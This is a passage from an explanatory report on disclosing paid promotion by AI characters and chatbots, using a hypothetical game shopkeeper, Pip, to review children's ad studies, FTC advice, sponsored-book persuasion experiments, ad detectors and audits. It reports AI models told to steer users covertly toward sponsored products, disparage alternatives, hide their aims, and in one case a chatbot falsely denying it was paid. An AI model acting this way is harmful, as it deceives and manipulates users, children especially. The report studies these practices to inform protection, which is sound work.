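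Average scepticism about advertising was almost the same with and without the lesson. An and colleagues scored the children's distrust of advertising in general from 1 to 5, and the averages were 3.04 with the lesson and 3.08 without it. But children who recognised the advergame as advertising scored 0.36 points higher than those who did not, when An and colleagues controlled for which lesson they had received. The lesson raised recognition by about 52 percentage points, so its effect through recognition should have raised average scepticism by 0.52 × 0.36, or about 0.19 points. The rest of the lesson's estimated effect was −0.24 points, too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The two effects add up to −0.05, close to the difference of −0.04 between the averages.

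An and colleagues conclude that a lesson about advertising makes children more sceptical of it only by helping them recognise it. That is plausible, but something else could increase both recognition and scepticism. For example, a child whose parents complain about advertising might recognise an advergame more quickly and also trust it less.

The children also answered the recognition question only minutes after playing a game that included the answer. The experiment shows that eight-year-olds can apply what they have just learned to a new game, but it doesn't show that they would remember it a month later in Pip's shop.

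Teaching children about advertising has had more effect when the advertising is on television. In research by Buijzen (2007), which An and colleagues cite, adults gave children facts about commercials. The children became more knowledgeable and more sceptical, liked the commercials less and were in turn less inclined to ask for the products. A commercial has a beginning and an end, so a child can use the facts while it is on. A brief explanation achieved less with older children watching influencer videos. *How Age and Disclosures of Sponsored Influencer Videos Affect Adolescents' Knowledge* describes an experiment with 406 Dutch students aged 12 to 16, some of whom first read a text about how brands and YouTubers work together and how YouTubers disclose it. The text made no detectable difference to how the disclosures affected their understanding.

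According to CCAM's *Announcement dissertation defence Esther Rozendaal*, Rozendaal's doctoral dissertation concluded that teaching alone is not enough and that children also need help using what they know. A lesson could train them to use that knowledge during play by having them stop the game whenever they think somebody has paid for a remark by a character like Pip.

### When the seller seems to be a friend

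The children in these experiments saw a brand in a game or watched an influencer on a screen, whereas Pip responds to children and remembers them. Grace Ahn, who studies children in virtual environments, told the FTC workshop that young children have a more transactional idea of friendship than adults do, so they may consider a character who gives them something a good friend. In her research, children readily perceived friendship and intimacy with bots that gave them points, gifts or simple, pre-programmed encouragement. Children also respond well to characters that look friendly, as most characters in children's games do.

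Pip could therefore win a young player's trust with a free potion, which costs the developer nothing. When Pip recommends the drink the next day, the child hears it from a character that has already given them something. Ahn said children find it hard to see that a character may have motives its appearance doesn't show. They may also be unsure who or what they are talking to. When Radesky asks patients whether the players they meet online are other children, they tend to answer, "Yeah, I think so." Ahn wants games to show children when a character is a bot and when a sponsor has paid for a message.

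App developers already use popular characters to encourage spending. Radesky described mobile games in which familiar characters from the game or television appear just as a child is deciding whether to buy something or keep playing. The same screens may have several confusing virtual currencies and a much larger button for subscribing than for refusing. In one of her examples, a free trial became an $8-a-week subscription after three days. An AI character such as Pip could also answer the child's objections one by one.

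Radesky's research on privacy suggests why a hidden sponsor is especially hard for children to imagine. When her team asked children aged 6 to 11 where their data went, the children reasoned from what they could see on the screen. Some thought YouTube kept it where the word "history" appears. A contract between a drink company and a game developer does not appear on the screen. Livingstone similarly noted that, with personalised advertising, a child has to know a good deal about the business to realise that a friend is seeing different messages. Two children talking about Pip at school might find that it recommended the drink to only one of them and conclude that Pip likes that child better.

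How much more a child would buy from a talking character is uncertain. The workshop took place in October 2022, weeks before ChatGPT's release, and the bots Ahn described were much simpler than Pip. If they could seem like friends, a character that remembers a child's birthday probably can too. But a child who likes a character may not buy what it recommends. The Froot Loops players preferred the cereal but were no keener to ask their parents for it. Zhang and colleagues note that few studies have systematically examined the specific risks children face while playing extended reality games.

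### The FTC staff's advice

In September 2023 FTC staff published a paper with the same title as the workshop. 4A's' *FTC Releases New Staff Perspective Paper on Harms to Kids and Teens* (2023), from the trade association for US advertising agencies, reports that the staff consider disclosures unlikely to be effective for younger children. Advertising Law Updates' *New FTC Staff Paper Addresses Dangers of Blurred Lines* quotes the staff's two reasons, both of which the experiments support. Children may not see or understand a disclosure, and even one they understand may be "insufficient to help kids identify and evaluate an embedded ad".

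The paper makes five recommendations and says none is necessarily enough on its own. The FTC has said it may bring cases over blurred advertising, but JD Supra's *No Silver Bullet* criticizes the paper for not making clear whether enforcement will change.

Its first recommendation is to keep advertising distinct from other content. Fairplay (2023), a children's advocacy group, and the Center for Digital Democracy called this a major shift for the agency. *Blurred Lines* (2023), a summary by the law firm Davis+Gilbert, lists the staff's suggestions for marking the boundary, including a short break, a different backdrop and a spoken line such as "we will be right back after these commercial messages". Preschoolers already use cues like these to recognise television commercials. An and Stern's disappointing result is weak evidence against the recommendation, because they added a notice that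 the game contained advertising but left the product inside the game.

Separation also makes ads easier for children to avoid. As Hudders pointed out, a child can leave the room during a television commercial, but avoiding an embedded ad means missing the entertainment. If the drink company has its own character behind a door at the back of Pip's shop, a child who isn't interested can stay in the shop. Some children would still go through the door and want the drink, but they would be more likely to notice that they had left the game for an advertisement.

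Where advertisers do mix advertising with entertainment, the staff recommend prominent disclosures, both spoken and written, when the product appears. They suggest a watermark that stays visible or returns at regular intervals in any area of a virtual world that is essentially an advertisement. They also want plainer wording, and Kelley Drye's *FTC Recommends Sharpening Blurred Lines When Advertising to Kids* gives their example, which begins "Company ABC paid me to show you this" and then says that the company wants the child to think about buying the product.

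The staff's sentence is much better than "sponsored". When van Reijmersdal asked children about that word, they said that sponsoring was a good thing, because their parents sponsored them to raise money for charity at school. They thought the brand was helping their favourite influencer. The staff's sentence makes this mistake less likely because it says who paid and what for. It would need some changes for Pip, since a child told that a company "paid me" might think Pip received the money. "A real drink company paid the people who made this game, so that I would tell you about its drink" is longer but accurate. The YouTube experiment suggests that such a sentence could improve understanding in the children who take it in, but gives no reason to expect that they would want the drink less.

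The third recommendation is a single, easily recognised icon for paid content, which Kelley Drye notes should accompany disclosures and not replace them. Van Reijmersdal was working with children in the Netherlands to design one, and hoped it would become as familiar as the symbols that warn of violence or drugs. An icon suits children who cannot yet read, and using the same one everywhere would spare children from learning a new label on each platform. But the project was unfinished when she described it. Some teenagers may also see 1,260 ads a day, by one calculation that Davis+Gilbert repeats, and they would soon stop noticing an icon that appeared on every ad. Van Reijmersdal also praised a group of Dutch YouTubers who wanted to state when a video was not sponsored, so that viewers would not have to guess what a missing label meant.

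The staff also recommend educating children, parents and teachers. Judging by the experiments, a short lesson is unlikely to stop children from wanting an advertised product, but that may be too strict a test. A child who knows that a company paid for Pip's praise and still wants the drink is at least choosing with more information. Children must recognise advertising before they can deliberately resist it, and five minutes of teaching greatly increased recognition. Unlike a label, teaching can also help when the developer breaks the rules, because a child who has learned to wonder who pays for a character's opinions might suspect Pip even without a notice.

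Teaching children to recognize advertising has limits, partly because relying on it is unfair. If schools and parents have to teach children about every new format, the children with the least support will fall furthest behind, and companies can change formats faster than schools can change lessons. Livingstone also worried about teaching children to distrust almost everything, when it is healthy for them to grow up believing that others broadly mean them well. A child who learned to suspect Pip of selling something whenever it was kind would be better protected but would probably enjoy the game less.

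The last recommendation is that platforms consider requiring creators to declare advertising and giving parents controls to limit or block it. This is the only one of the five that could protect a child who understands nothing about advertising. The controls require some effort from parents, and the staff reject the idea that parents alone can watch every screen. Practical help seems to make a difference. When Ahn's team alerted parents to what their children were doing and gave them guidance, the parents stepped in more actively and at better moments. A platform could also switch off paid remarks by default for young players, so that busy parents would not have to find the setting. It could do this for Pip's remarks only if the developer had declared the drink company's payment.

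## Whether labels protect people when an AI agent does the persuading

The labels described so far appeared with articles, television programmes, videos and simple games, which do not adapt to the audience's reactions, whereas Pip's next line depends on what the player has just said. A player who ignores the first mention of the drink may hear a more tempting one a minute later, while the label stays the same. In several recent experiments, people talked to an AI model that was promoting something. All the participants were adults, and none of the conversations took place in a game.

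### Choosing a book with a biased assistant

The most detailed evidence about selling comes from Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. They asked 2,012 US adults who regularly read e-books to choose one from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles, and participants expected to receive the book they chose. Some used an ordinary search page, while the others chatted with an assistant running on one of five models: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2, Qwen3 235b, Claude Opus 4.5 or DeepSeek v3.2.

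Whenever the assistant searched the catalogue, it received five books, and the software marked one at random as sponsored. Sponsored books were therefore as good a match as the others on average, and someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time.

On the search page, sponsored books appeared first, without a label. One version of the assistant also put the sponsored book first but gave it only its ordinary description. A second was instructed to steer people strongly towards sponsored books and never mention the sponsorship. A third kept the selling instructions, but participants read a warning that the chatbot would promote some products and saw a "Sponsored" label beside each of those products. The fourth was instructed to persuade people without their noticing.

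| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Said they noticed bias | Identification score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored book first | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% |
| Chat with persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% |
| Chat with persuasion, warning and label | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% |
| Chat with hidden persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% |

The identification score is the share of the books people named as promoted that were actually sponsored, averaged across participants. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero.

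Chatting instead of searching made little difference by itself, since chance could easily explain the gap between 22.4% and 26.8%. The share of people who chose a sponsored book more than doubled when the models were instructed to persuade. The five models did not differ significantly, so a developer could probably get similar results from any of them.

### How much the label helped

With the same persuasion, 61.2% of people chose a sponsored book when they saw no warning or labels, and 55.5% did when they saw both, a difference of 5.7 percentage points. Chance alone would produce 20%, so persuasion added 41.2 points without the warning and labels and 35.5 points with them. Together, the warning and labels removed about 14% of the effect.

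The difference was not statistically significant, but the label may still have helped. The two rates have standard errors of 2.4 and 2.5 points, so the standard error of the difference is √(2.4² + 2.5²), or about 3.5. The 95% interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, runs from a fall of roughly 12.5 points to a rise of about 1. Salvi and colleagues chose group sizes to detect a difference of about 10 points, so they could easily have missed a smaller benefit. Even a fall of 12.5 points would have removed only about 30% of the AI's persuasive effect, and nearly half the participants would still have chosen a sponsored book.

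This comparison is also weaker than it looks in the table because the two groups took part in separate studies. The unlabelled persuasion group took part between 19 and 26 January 2026, and the labelled group between 9 and 11 February. Salvi and colleagues recruited both in the same way, and the few weeks between them probably made little difference, but the groups could have differed in ways that random assignment within a single study would have balanced.

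The labelled version also instructed the model to disclose the sponsorship whenever it mentioned a sponsored book outside the product display. The model's sales technique hardly changed, except that it occasionally presented sponsorship as a sign of quality. Pip could do the same by telling a player that only the best drinks get a sponsor.

Everyone in the labelled group had received a warning, but only 39.9% said they had noticed any bias. The survey did not ask whether people had seen a label, so some of the others may have seen the labels and decided that open promotion was not bias. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people registered the label without connecting it to the assistant's arguments. Those who did notice bias could usually identify it, with an average identification score of 87.3% with the label and 80.1% without it. Most of the failure to identify bias therefore came from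 people who had not noticed any.

Participants could then keep their book or take a dollar instead. Between 30.3% and 38.7% kept the book, with no significant difference between any two groups. Salvi and colleagues then explained the experiment, identified the sponsored books and offered the choice again. In the labelled group, 23 of the 155 people who had kept their book now took the dollar, compared with 26 of 152 in the unlabelled persuasion group. If people had already learned everything they wanted to know from the label, the explanation should have changed far fewer minds in the labelled group than in the unlabelled one. But the explanation also described the experiment as a study of manipulation, which might have put people off a book they would otherwise have been happy with.

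### What the assistant did to the other books

Salvi and colleagues classified the techniques the models used. Under the plain persuasion instructions, the models used superlatives and emotional language 96 points more often for sponsored books than for the rest. They also wrote an average of 67 more words about each sponsored book.

Playing down the alternatives predicted success best. The estimated success rate was about 21 points higher when the model added caveats or warnings to all the other books and none to the sponsored ones than when it treated both kinds of book alike. The corresponding differences were 19 points for giving the other books flat, minimal descriptions and 12 points for connecting the sponsored book to the reader's tastes.

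These are associations and may not be causal, because the models chose their own techniques. For example, a reader with vague tastes might prompt more caveats and also be easier to persuade. The analysis might also understate the effect of superlatives, because the models used them in nearly every conversation, which left few conversations without them for comparison.

If the pattern holds, it helps explain why the label had so little effect. Only the sponsored book was labeled, but much of the persuasion came from the descriptions of the other four. Suppose Pip tells a tired player that the healing potion tastes of pond water and then offers a cold can marked "Paid ad". The label gives the player no reason to doubt the remark about the potion.

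The results for the hidden version support the same conclusion. To avoid suspicion, its instructions asked for descriptions of similar length, and the gap between sponsored and other books in how often the models gave them flat descriptions shrank from 42 points to 8. The share of people choosing a sponsored book was 20.5 points lower than with open persuasion, a drop more than three times as large as the one associated with the label. Requiring agents to describe rival products as fully as sponsored ones might therefore protect people more than a label does. But the hidden version was still dangerous, because people chose sponsored books at twice the rate expected by chance and few could tell which books it had promoted.

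A novel costs a few dollars, and these participants weren't paying for it. They might have examined a labelled recommendation more carefully if they had been buying a washing machine. But a real advertiser would target the people most likely to want its product, which could make persuasion stronger than it was with randomly chosen books.

### A link at the bottom of the answer

*GenAI Advertising* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) tested 179 US adults who weren't shopping. They spent about half an hour using a chatbot for tasks such as planning meals or writing a cover letter, and the researchers did not mention advertising beforehand. The chatbot ran on GPT-3.5 or the more capable GPT-4o. Some participants got answers without ads, and others got answers with products worked into the text, either with no notice or with a small blue "Sponsored" link at the bottom right. Clicking the link opened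 a window that explained the targeting and listed the advertised products.

About half of the 58 people who had the link did not notice it, and four clicked on it. (The figure is two in the slides by Tang, Sun and colleagues for *Ads That Talk Back*, a later version of the paper.) Only seven people in the experiment clicked on any link in the chatbot's answers, so a general reluctance to click may partly explain the small number. Almost nobody saw the details in the window, including which products were advertisements.

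People rated GPT-4o's answers with unlabelled ads as more credible and helpful than its answers without ads, and some mistook the product links for references. With the "Sponsored" link, the ratings were lower and people trusted the chatbot less. Each combination of model and ad condition had only about 30 people, so the size of these differences is uncertain.

As with online publishers, this gives an operator a reason to choose a label that people will overlook. However, the penalty seems to depend on the setting. People expect some selling when they shop, but not when they ask for help with a cover letter. In the book experiment, participants rated their overall experience 4.03 out of 5 with the label and 4.16 without it, both higher than the 3.85 for the search page.

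One participant found that the chatbot had listed Canva, a design service, among the applicant's interests in the letter. A label below the chatbot's answer would be left out when the applicant copied the letter into an email, so the employer would read the advertisement as the applicant's own words.

### Asking whether someone paid for the answer

Many people questioned the chatbot instead of using the link. Tang and colleagues counted roughly 18 participants who asked it about the advertising, though it is unclear how many of them had the link. One asked whether it was a "spokesbot" for a brand it had mentioned three times. Others told it to leave the products out. One participant asked whether it was being paid to advertise, was told no, and later complained, "It LIED to me." The participant called the answer "technically true" but misleading.

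A duty to answer truthfully would fit this behaviour. When a user asks "are you paid to say this?", the operator would have to ensure that the agent answers correctly. Section 5 of the FTC Act may already partly require this. If Pip falsely says no, the developer has made an explicit claim about payment, and the FTC no longer has to argue about what players infer from silence.

To comply, the developer would first have to give the model information about the sponsorship. If the drink company paid for a page in Pip's item guide, Pip's instructions might not mention a sponsor, and the model would have no basis for saying yes. The developer could add a list of sponsors to the instructions, or have separate software recognise the question and show a fixed reply.

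The duty would also have to override other instructions. In every chat version of the book experiment, the model had instructions not to reveal its system prompt, and a model could follow a similar instruction by refusing to discuss its sponsor. An instruction to stay in character could also cause problems, because Pip could reply "Paid? On a shopkeeper's wages?" without answering the question. "Nobody pays me" would also be a bad answer, even though it is literally true because the money goes to the developer. An adequate reply would be "Yes. The company that makes this drink pays the people who made this game."

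ChatGPT normally cannot see ads shown separately from its answers, so it could not reliably say which company had paid for one. It could still explain that a labelled ad may appear below the answer and that, under OpenAI's rules, advertisers do not influence the answer.

An answer to a direct question has one great advantage over a label because the user is already attentive. It can also disclose influence where there is no obvious place to put a label. For example, a player could ask why Pip keeps suggesting the inn and learn that the vending machine's owner pays for the visits.

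But people have to suspect something before they ask. In the book experiment, 22.3% of people noticed bias when the persuasion was unlabelled, and 14.6% did when the model hid it. Even if they all asked and got a true answer, more than three-quarters of users would still not be told. A young child who thinks of Pip as a friend is even less likely to ask. The duty therefore works best alongside a label.

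Tang and colleagues would go further and let people control advertising through the conversation, for example by asking the chatbot to show fewer ads or highlight the parts of its answers that sponsors influenced. In their experiment, GPT-4o generally prioritized users' requests to remove ads, while GPT-3.5 struggled to comply.

### Telling people what the agent is trying to do

A newer experiment, reported in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), tested a much fuller disclosure. In it, 1,500 UK adults talked to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 government policies. Some saw no notice, and others saw a prominent "AI-generated" label before and during the chat. A third of the participants saw that label and a card that quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would defend, its method of persuasion and its orders not to reveal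 its goal. The chatbot had the same instructions in every case and no information about which notice people had seen.

Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale with no notice, 13.1 points with the AI label and 6.3 points with the card. Nearly everyone remembered the AI label, but it added little information because at least 98% of people in every group knew they had been talking to a chatbot. This is a problem for the state laws that require companies to identify a bot, and for the similar rule in the European Union's AI Act that took effect on 2 August 2026. Such notices may have other uses, but the AI label did not protect people against persuasion in this experiment.

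The card halved the effect. People who saw it were more aware that someone had tried to persuade them, and they mentally argued back more. They did not become noticeably angrier or end the conversation sooner, but they thought worse of the campaign behind the chatbot and supported stronger penalties for it.

A "Sponsored" label may fail because it says too little, but the two experiments also differ in other ways. Many people already have opinions on public policy and arguments to support them, while someone choosing a novel has no position to defend. People who saw the card also learned that the chatbot had been instructed to hide its purpose, which would make most people suspicious. A developer that openly discloses its sponsor has no such instruction to reveal, so its card might have less effect.

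Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested the card as a whole, so they cannot say which part mattered. They also chose policies on which earlier chatbots had persuaded people. They warn that the effect may weaken as people get used to such cards.

For Pip, a similar card could read, "A drink company pays us. We told Pip to recommend its drink when players say they are tired." This is more useful than "Sponsored" because players learn when to be careful. The developer could also disclose framing by adding that Pip has instructions to suggest caffeine instead of sleep. Players could read the card in a few seconds before their first conversation. The experiment on policies gives some reason to expect the card to work better than an ordinary label, but researchers would need to test it with a product and with children.

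The card also depends on the developer's honesty. A developer that wanted to mislead players could publish a harmless version of Pip's instructions and run a different one. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore argue that such disclosures should be binding and open to audit.

### Where people prefer a labelled ad

A label can also affect where an operator puts its ads. Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMAdBench*, placed the same ad before an AI model's answer, early in it, late in it or after it. They used 258 conversations and asked people to compare two positions at a time, once with the ad unmarked and once with it marked "Sponsored". They then calculated a preference score for each position. The four scores add up to 1, so a score of 0.25 means people neither favoured nor avoided that position.

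| Position | Overall preference, unlabelled | Overall preference, labelled | Likelihood of clicking, unlabelled | Likelihood of clicking, labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late in the answer | 0.352 | 0.252 | 0.199 | Lower than after the answer |
| After the answer | 0.281 | 0.364 | 0.325 | 0.369 |

People preferred the ad inside the answer, near the end, when it had no label, and after the answer when it had one. They also said they would be most likely to click an ad placed after the answer, whether or not it had a label.

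An operator that doesn't have to label its ads can therefore please readers by working the ads into the text, where they interrupt less. When ads must be labelled, readers prefer them separate from the text and also expect to click on them most there, so the operator has less reason to mix advertising with advice. So a labelling rule could encourage operators to separate ads from advice, and help even users who never read the label.

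The experiment doesn't show whether labels protect anyone, because Ai and colleagues asked people to compare positions, not to choose a product with and without a label. Participants also knew they were judging ads, and they only said which one they would click. Someone who asks for a recipe and doesn't expect an ad may react differently.

### Leaving the label to software

Some people may let an AI agent shop and read the labels for them. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop where Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each chose one of eight products. They varied the prices, ratings and positions, and added tags such as "Sponsored" and "Overall Pick" at random. Other things being equal, the models were less likely to choose a product marked "Sponsored" and more likely to choose one marked "Overall Pick".

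In that shop, the label made agents less likely to choose sponsored products, as its supporters would expect. But the tags were assigned at random, regardless of quality, so an agent that penalized every sponsored product would sometimes pass over the best one. A shop could also avoid the penalty by promoting the product with an endorsement such as "Overall Pick".

Sellers can also influence agents by changing other parts of the page. In a quarter of the tests, editing a product's description once with AI significantly increased how often the models chose it. Model updates can change agents' behaviour too. An update to Gemini changed its preference from the bottom row of products to the top, and a future update could just as easily change how a model treats sponsored items.

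A person can also ask an assistant to present the choice differently. Maier and colleagues tested a request that asked for a comparison table and told the assistant to pick the cheapest acceptable flight. It nearly eliminated recommendations of the expensive sponsored flights. When they gave the models a similar instruction about price without asking for a table, the ten open-weight models recommended a sponsored flight only 2.4% of the time, almost as rarely as with the table request. The price instruction may therefore account for most of the improvement.

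That makes the method hard to apply where no simple rule identifies the best choice, as with novels, since few readers want the cheapest acceptable one. A table giving the same facts about every book could still help readers, because it would leave the assistant less room to play down the alternatives.

Asking the models to drop their role and act as an independent adviser worked less well. The open-weight models still recommended the sponsored flight 20.1% of the time, and some seemed to treat the request as role-play. A player who asks Pip to stop being a shopkeeper for a moment could have the same problem. The tests involved no human users, so they also don't show how many people would think to ask this.

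### Labels on separated ads and woven-in promotion

People can ignore a labelled ad that is separate from the assistant's answer and still use the answer, provided the operator has kept the two apart. The book experiment suggests that this separation matters more than the label. When the assistant put the sponsored book first but described it neutrally, 26.8% of people chose a sponsored book, 34.4 percentage points fewer than when it tried to persuade them. The difference associated with the warning and label was a sixth as large. The neutral version was not quite a separated ad, because the sponsored book appeared unlabelled among the assistant's recommendations, but the assistant did not argue for it.

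When an AI agent weaves promotion into its replies, a label can inform people without changing their choices much. The warning and label roughly doubled the identification score, but most participants still chose a sponsored book. People who know about a sponsor can also complain, ask questions or use another service. Explaining more fully what the agent is trying to do looks more promising, though the evidence so far comes from politics.

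Choosing the sponsored product is not necessarily a mistake. Qiu and Mei point out that people with little time may benefit when a system finds relevant products and summarises good evidence about them. A reader who sees that a novel is sponsored, likes the sound of it and chooses it may have used the label as intended. In the book experiment, people whom the assistant tried to persuade were about as confident in their choice as those who used the search page. On this view, the 55.5% who chose a sponsored book despite the label may include many people the assistant served well.

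The argument is strongest for products like those books, which were no worse on average than the alternatives. But a "Sponsored" label looks the same on products that are worse value. In the flight-booking tests, the sponsored ticket cost about twice as much for a similar journey, so a traveller who took the advice would have overpaid by hundreds of dollars.

An operator could make a labelled recommendation more useful by accepting sponsors only for products the agent would have shortlisted anyway, and by having the agent describe the alternatives just as fully and state any price difference. A game character like Pip might say that a drink company pays for the recommendation and that water or a short rest would also help. A player could reasonably trust that advice, although the drink company would probably pay less for it.

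## How undisclosed selling by an AI agent can be detected and proved

An investigator can replay a television commercial that breaks the rules and see what every viewer saw, and a sponsored video often stays online for years. Pip's replies are harder to check because Pip writes each one for a single player, who may be the only person ever to read or hear it. Pip may also praise the drink only to tired players. A player who complains can offer a screenshot at best, which would show that Pip recommended the drink but not that anyone had paid for the recommendation.

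Many users have suspicions that they cannot check. In January 2026, after OpenAI had announced ads but before it began testing them, *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (2026) reported "rampant speculation" among users who believed they saw paid placements in ChatGPT's responses. OpenAI gives an assurance that ads do not influence the answers, but to check it, users would need access to the training data or to fine-tuning (the extra training that adapts a finished model), according to *OpenAI's New Business Model* from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. Pip's players would more likely need to see one sentence in the system prompt, which they can't see either.

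An investigator can run software over Pip's replies to look for advertising, send test players into the game, or obtain the developer's records.

### Software that looks for ads

Heineking, Pertsch and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles*, trained seven detectors on replies from four AI search services. Other models had inserted ads into about a third of the replies. To imitate advertisers trying to avoid detection, the researchers then had models rewrite the 1,904 ads in the test set in new styles, some open and some covert, some emotional and some factual. A covert ad might mention the product as one option among several. The table shows the share of ads that five of the detectors found.

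| Detector | Familiar ads | Covert, factual ads written by newer models |
|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT, judging each word in context | 99.8% | 98.9% |
| BERT, judging each word in context | 98.3% | 90.5% |
| ModernBERT, judging pairs of sentences | 97.7% | 80.8% |
| MPNet, judging pairs of sentences | 92.6% | 59.2% |
| Random forest, checking which words a sentence contains | 91.4% | 43.0% |

The best detector missed 3 of the 1,904 familiar ads and no more than 22 in any of the new styles. The random forest missed more than half of the covert ads, but it is one of the few detectors that would run easily on a phone. A parent who wanted to check a child's chats with Pip on the family tablet, without sending them to anyone, would have to use this kind of detector, which is the most likely to miss covert ads.

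False alarms become a problem when ads are rare. The best detector's precision of 99.5% implies that it wrongly flagged about 10 of the 4,316 replies without ads, or 0.23%. Suppose Pip gives 100,000 replies and 100 of them contain a paid mention. The detector would find about 99 of those and wrongly flag roughly 230 others, so about seven in ten of its flags would be wrong.

These results probably overstate how well the detectors would work in practice. In the test, a model added each ad to a finished reply, so the detectors learned to spot additions. The drink company's instruction would shape Pip's reply from the start, and Heineking and colleagues haven't yet tested ads of that kind. Qiu and Mei point out that the evidence on detectors doesn't cover framing or redirection either. A detector trained on product mentions has little to find when Pip stops recommending sleep.

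Even a perfect detector could not distinguish paid praise from unpaid praise with the same wording. An investigator can use a detector to decide which of 100,000 replies to read first, but not to establish a material connection.

### Test accounts

*Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026), a Brookings Institution article, discusses a large audit of who sees ads in ChatGPT. According to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them*, the researchers created 91 accounts to represent users of different incomes and ethnic groups, ran 335 prompts in more than 127,000 conversations, and collected 3,602 ads from 191 advertisers. The ads were clearly separate from ChatGPT's answers, as OpenAI had promised.

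Accounts representing poorer neighbourhoods were more likely to get ads. The odds fell by 2% for every extra $1,000 of median household income, so an income $20,000 higher would lower them by about a third (0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67). The audit could not establish the cause, and it does not show that OpenAI was targeting poorer users. Reading OpenAI's published rules alone would not have revealed the pattern.

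The choice of prompts strongly affects what an audit finds. This audit collected about 3 ads per 100 conversations. Robinson (2026), in *ChatGPT Shows an Ad in 1 in 8 Responses*, counted ads in 13% of more than 400,000 responses. Kitson (2026), in *ChatGPT shows adverts for a quarter of commercial search queries*, reports that the marketing firm SE Ranking found them on 25% to 30% of commercial queries. All three figures could be right, since the testers asked different questions at different times. An auditor who talks to Pip only about lanterns may never see it mention the drink.

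A new account also misses anything the operator shows only to users it already has information about. ChatGPT chooses ads partly based on past chats and, according to an OpenAI statement quoted in Battelle's *First Look at OpenAI Ads* (2026), past interactions with ads. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Ads Can Target Users by Email, Phone Number and Android ID* (2026) reports that the news site 404 Media bought ads in ChatGPT and found that advertisers can upload lists of the people they want to reach. A researcher's invented user would not normally be on such a list.

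Researchers can partly make up for this by giving their accounts a history. For *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), an audit of advertising to minors on TikTok, researchers spent a day building up each account's interests before collecting data. They also paired accounts aged 16 to 17 with accounts aged 20 to 21, a gap small enough that differences in what they saw would reflect legal status rather than generational tastes. The same design would show whether Pip sells harder to players who say they are under 18.

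A tester can't follow a fixed script with Pip for long, because each message has to fit Pip's last reply. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) describes test accounts run by an AI model that plays a person of a given age, city, education and political outlook. Such a model could play a tired nine-year-old in hundreds of conversations without involving a real child. However, the developer might notice the test accounts and switch off the promotion for any account that resembles them.

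The ChatGPT audit could count ads because ChatGPT sets them apart from its answers. If Pip promotes the drink in ordinary speech without a label, an auditor can use test accounts to record how often Pip recommends it, but still has to find out why.

### Traces of payment

Payment sometimes leaves evidence that outsiders can find. Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026), in *Ads for Agents*, looked for ads in the tools that AI agents use, such as product searches. They examined servers that offer these tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to outside services. In November 2026, 101,363 servers responded without a password, and 579 of them (0.57%) showed evidence of advertising. Another 159,724 addresses required credentials, so the true number of servers with ads may be higher.

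One study collected 6,499 ads that servers sent to AI agents, and only 9.3% carried an explicit sponsored label. But many of the links contained an affiliate code, which identifies who earns a commission if somebody buys. The code is evidence of a commercial tie, even without knowing what the server would have recommended otherwise. The researchers did not confirm that anyone was paid, and 64.9% of the links hid their destination. The study examined only what the server sent to the agent, so it doesn't show how often a label reaches the user.

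If Pip orders snacks through such a server, an auditor might find the developer's referral code in the link. The game would contain no such code if the developer received a flat fee for having Pip say "there is always a cold can under the counter".

Unusual wording can also point to a source. In *GEOHunter*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a network that publishes promotional articles on Chinese websites so that assistants will find and repeat them. When they asked Baidu's assistant to rank road bikes, it described a hierarchy of "one king and four queens" in two of three runs. The brand it called king was a client of the network, and 51 of the 98 pages the assistant cited had the brand or the hierarchy in their titles. If Pip used an odd phrase from the drink company's marketing brief, an investigator could trace the phrase the same way.

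Tang, Wang and colleagues bought two articles for a company they had invented, so that they would have some cases they knew were paid. They then followed client names from those articles to 3,755 accounts that they judged to be part of the network. In an earlier audit, Matias, Hounsel and Feamster (2021), in *Software-Supported Audits of Decision-Making Systems*, had volunteers pose as customers and post 477 ads to test how Facebook and Google enforced their rules on political advertising.

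An auditor could invent a soft drink and offer to pay Pip's developer to have Pip recommend it. No model could have learned about the drink in training, so Pip would almost never mention it without payment. Even a few recommendations would therefore show that the payment had worked. This would prove that the developer sells undisclosed recommendations, but not that the maker of the real drink had bought any.

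### An audit of Pip

Suppose Pip recommends the real drink in 20% of conversations with tired players when nobody is paying, and an auditor wants to detect a rise to 30%. The auditor accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if payment has no effect, and wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real (80% power). The number of conversations needed in each group is

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.70) / (0.30 − 0.20)² ≈ 290

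The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The other terms describe how much the results vary by chance and how large a difference the auditor is looking for. The audit therefore requires about 290 conversations with payment on and 290 with it off. If the rates are exactly as assumed, Pip recommends the drink in 87 conversations with payment on and 58 with it off. The estimated effect is then 10 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3 to 17.

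At five minutes each, 580 conversations take one person about 48 hours, which is little work for an audit. Detecting a small effect requires many more conversations.

| Rate without payment | Rate with payment | Conversations needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30% | 290 |
| 20% | 25% | 1,090 |
| 20% | 22% | 6,500 |
| 20% | 21% | 25,600 |

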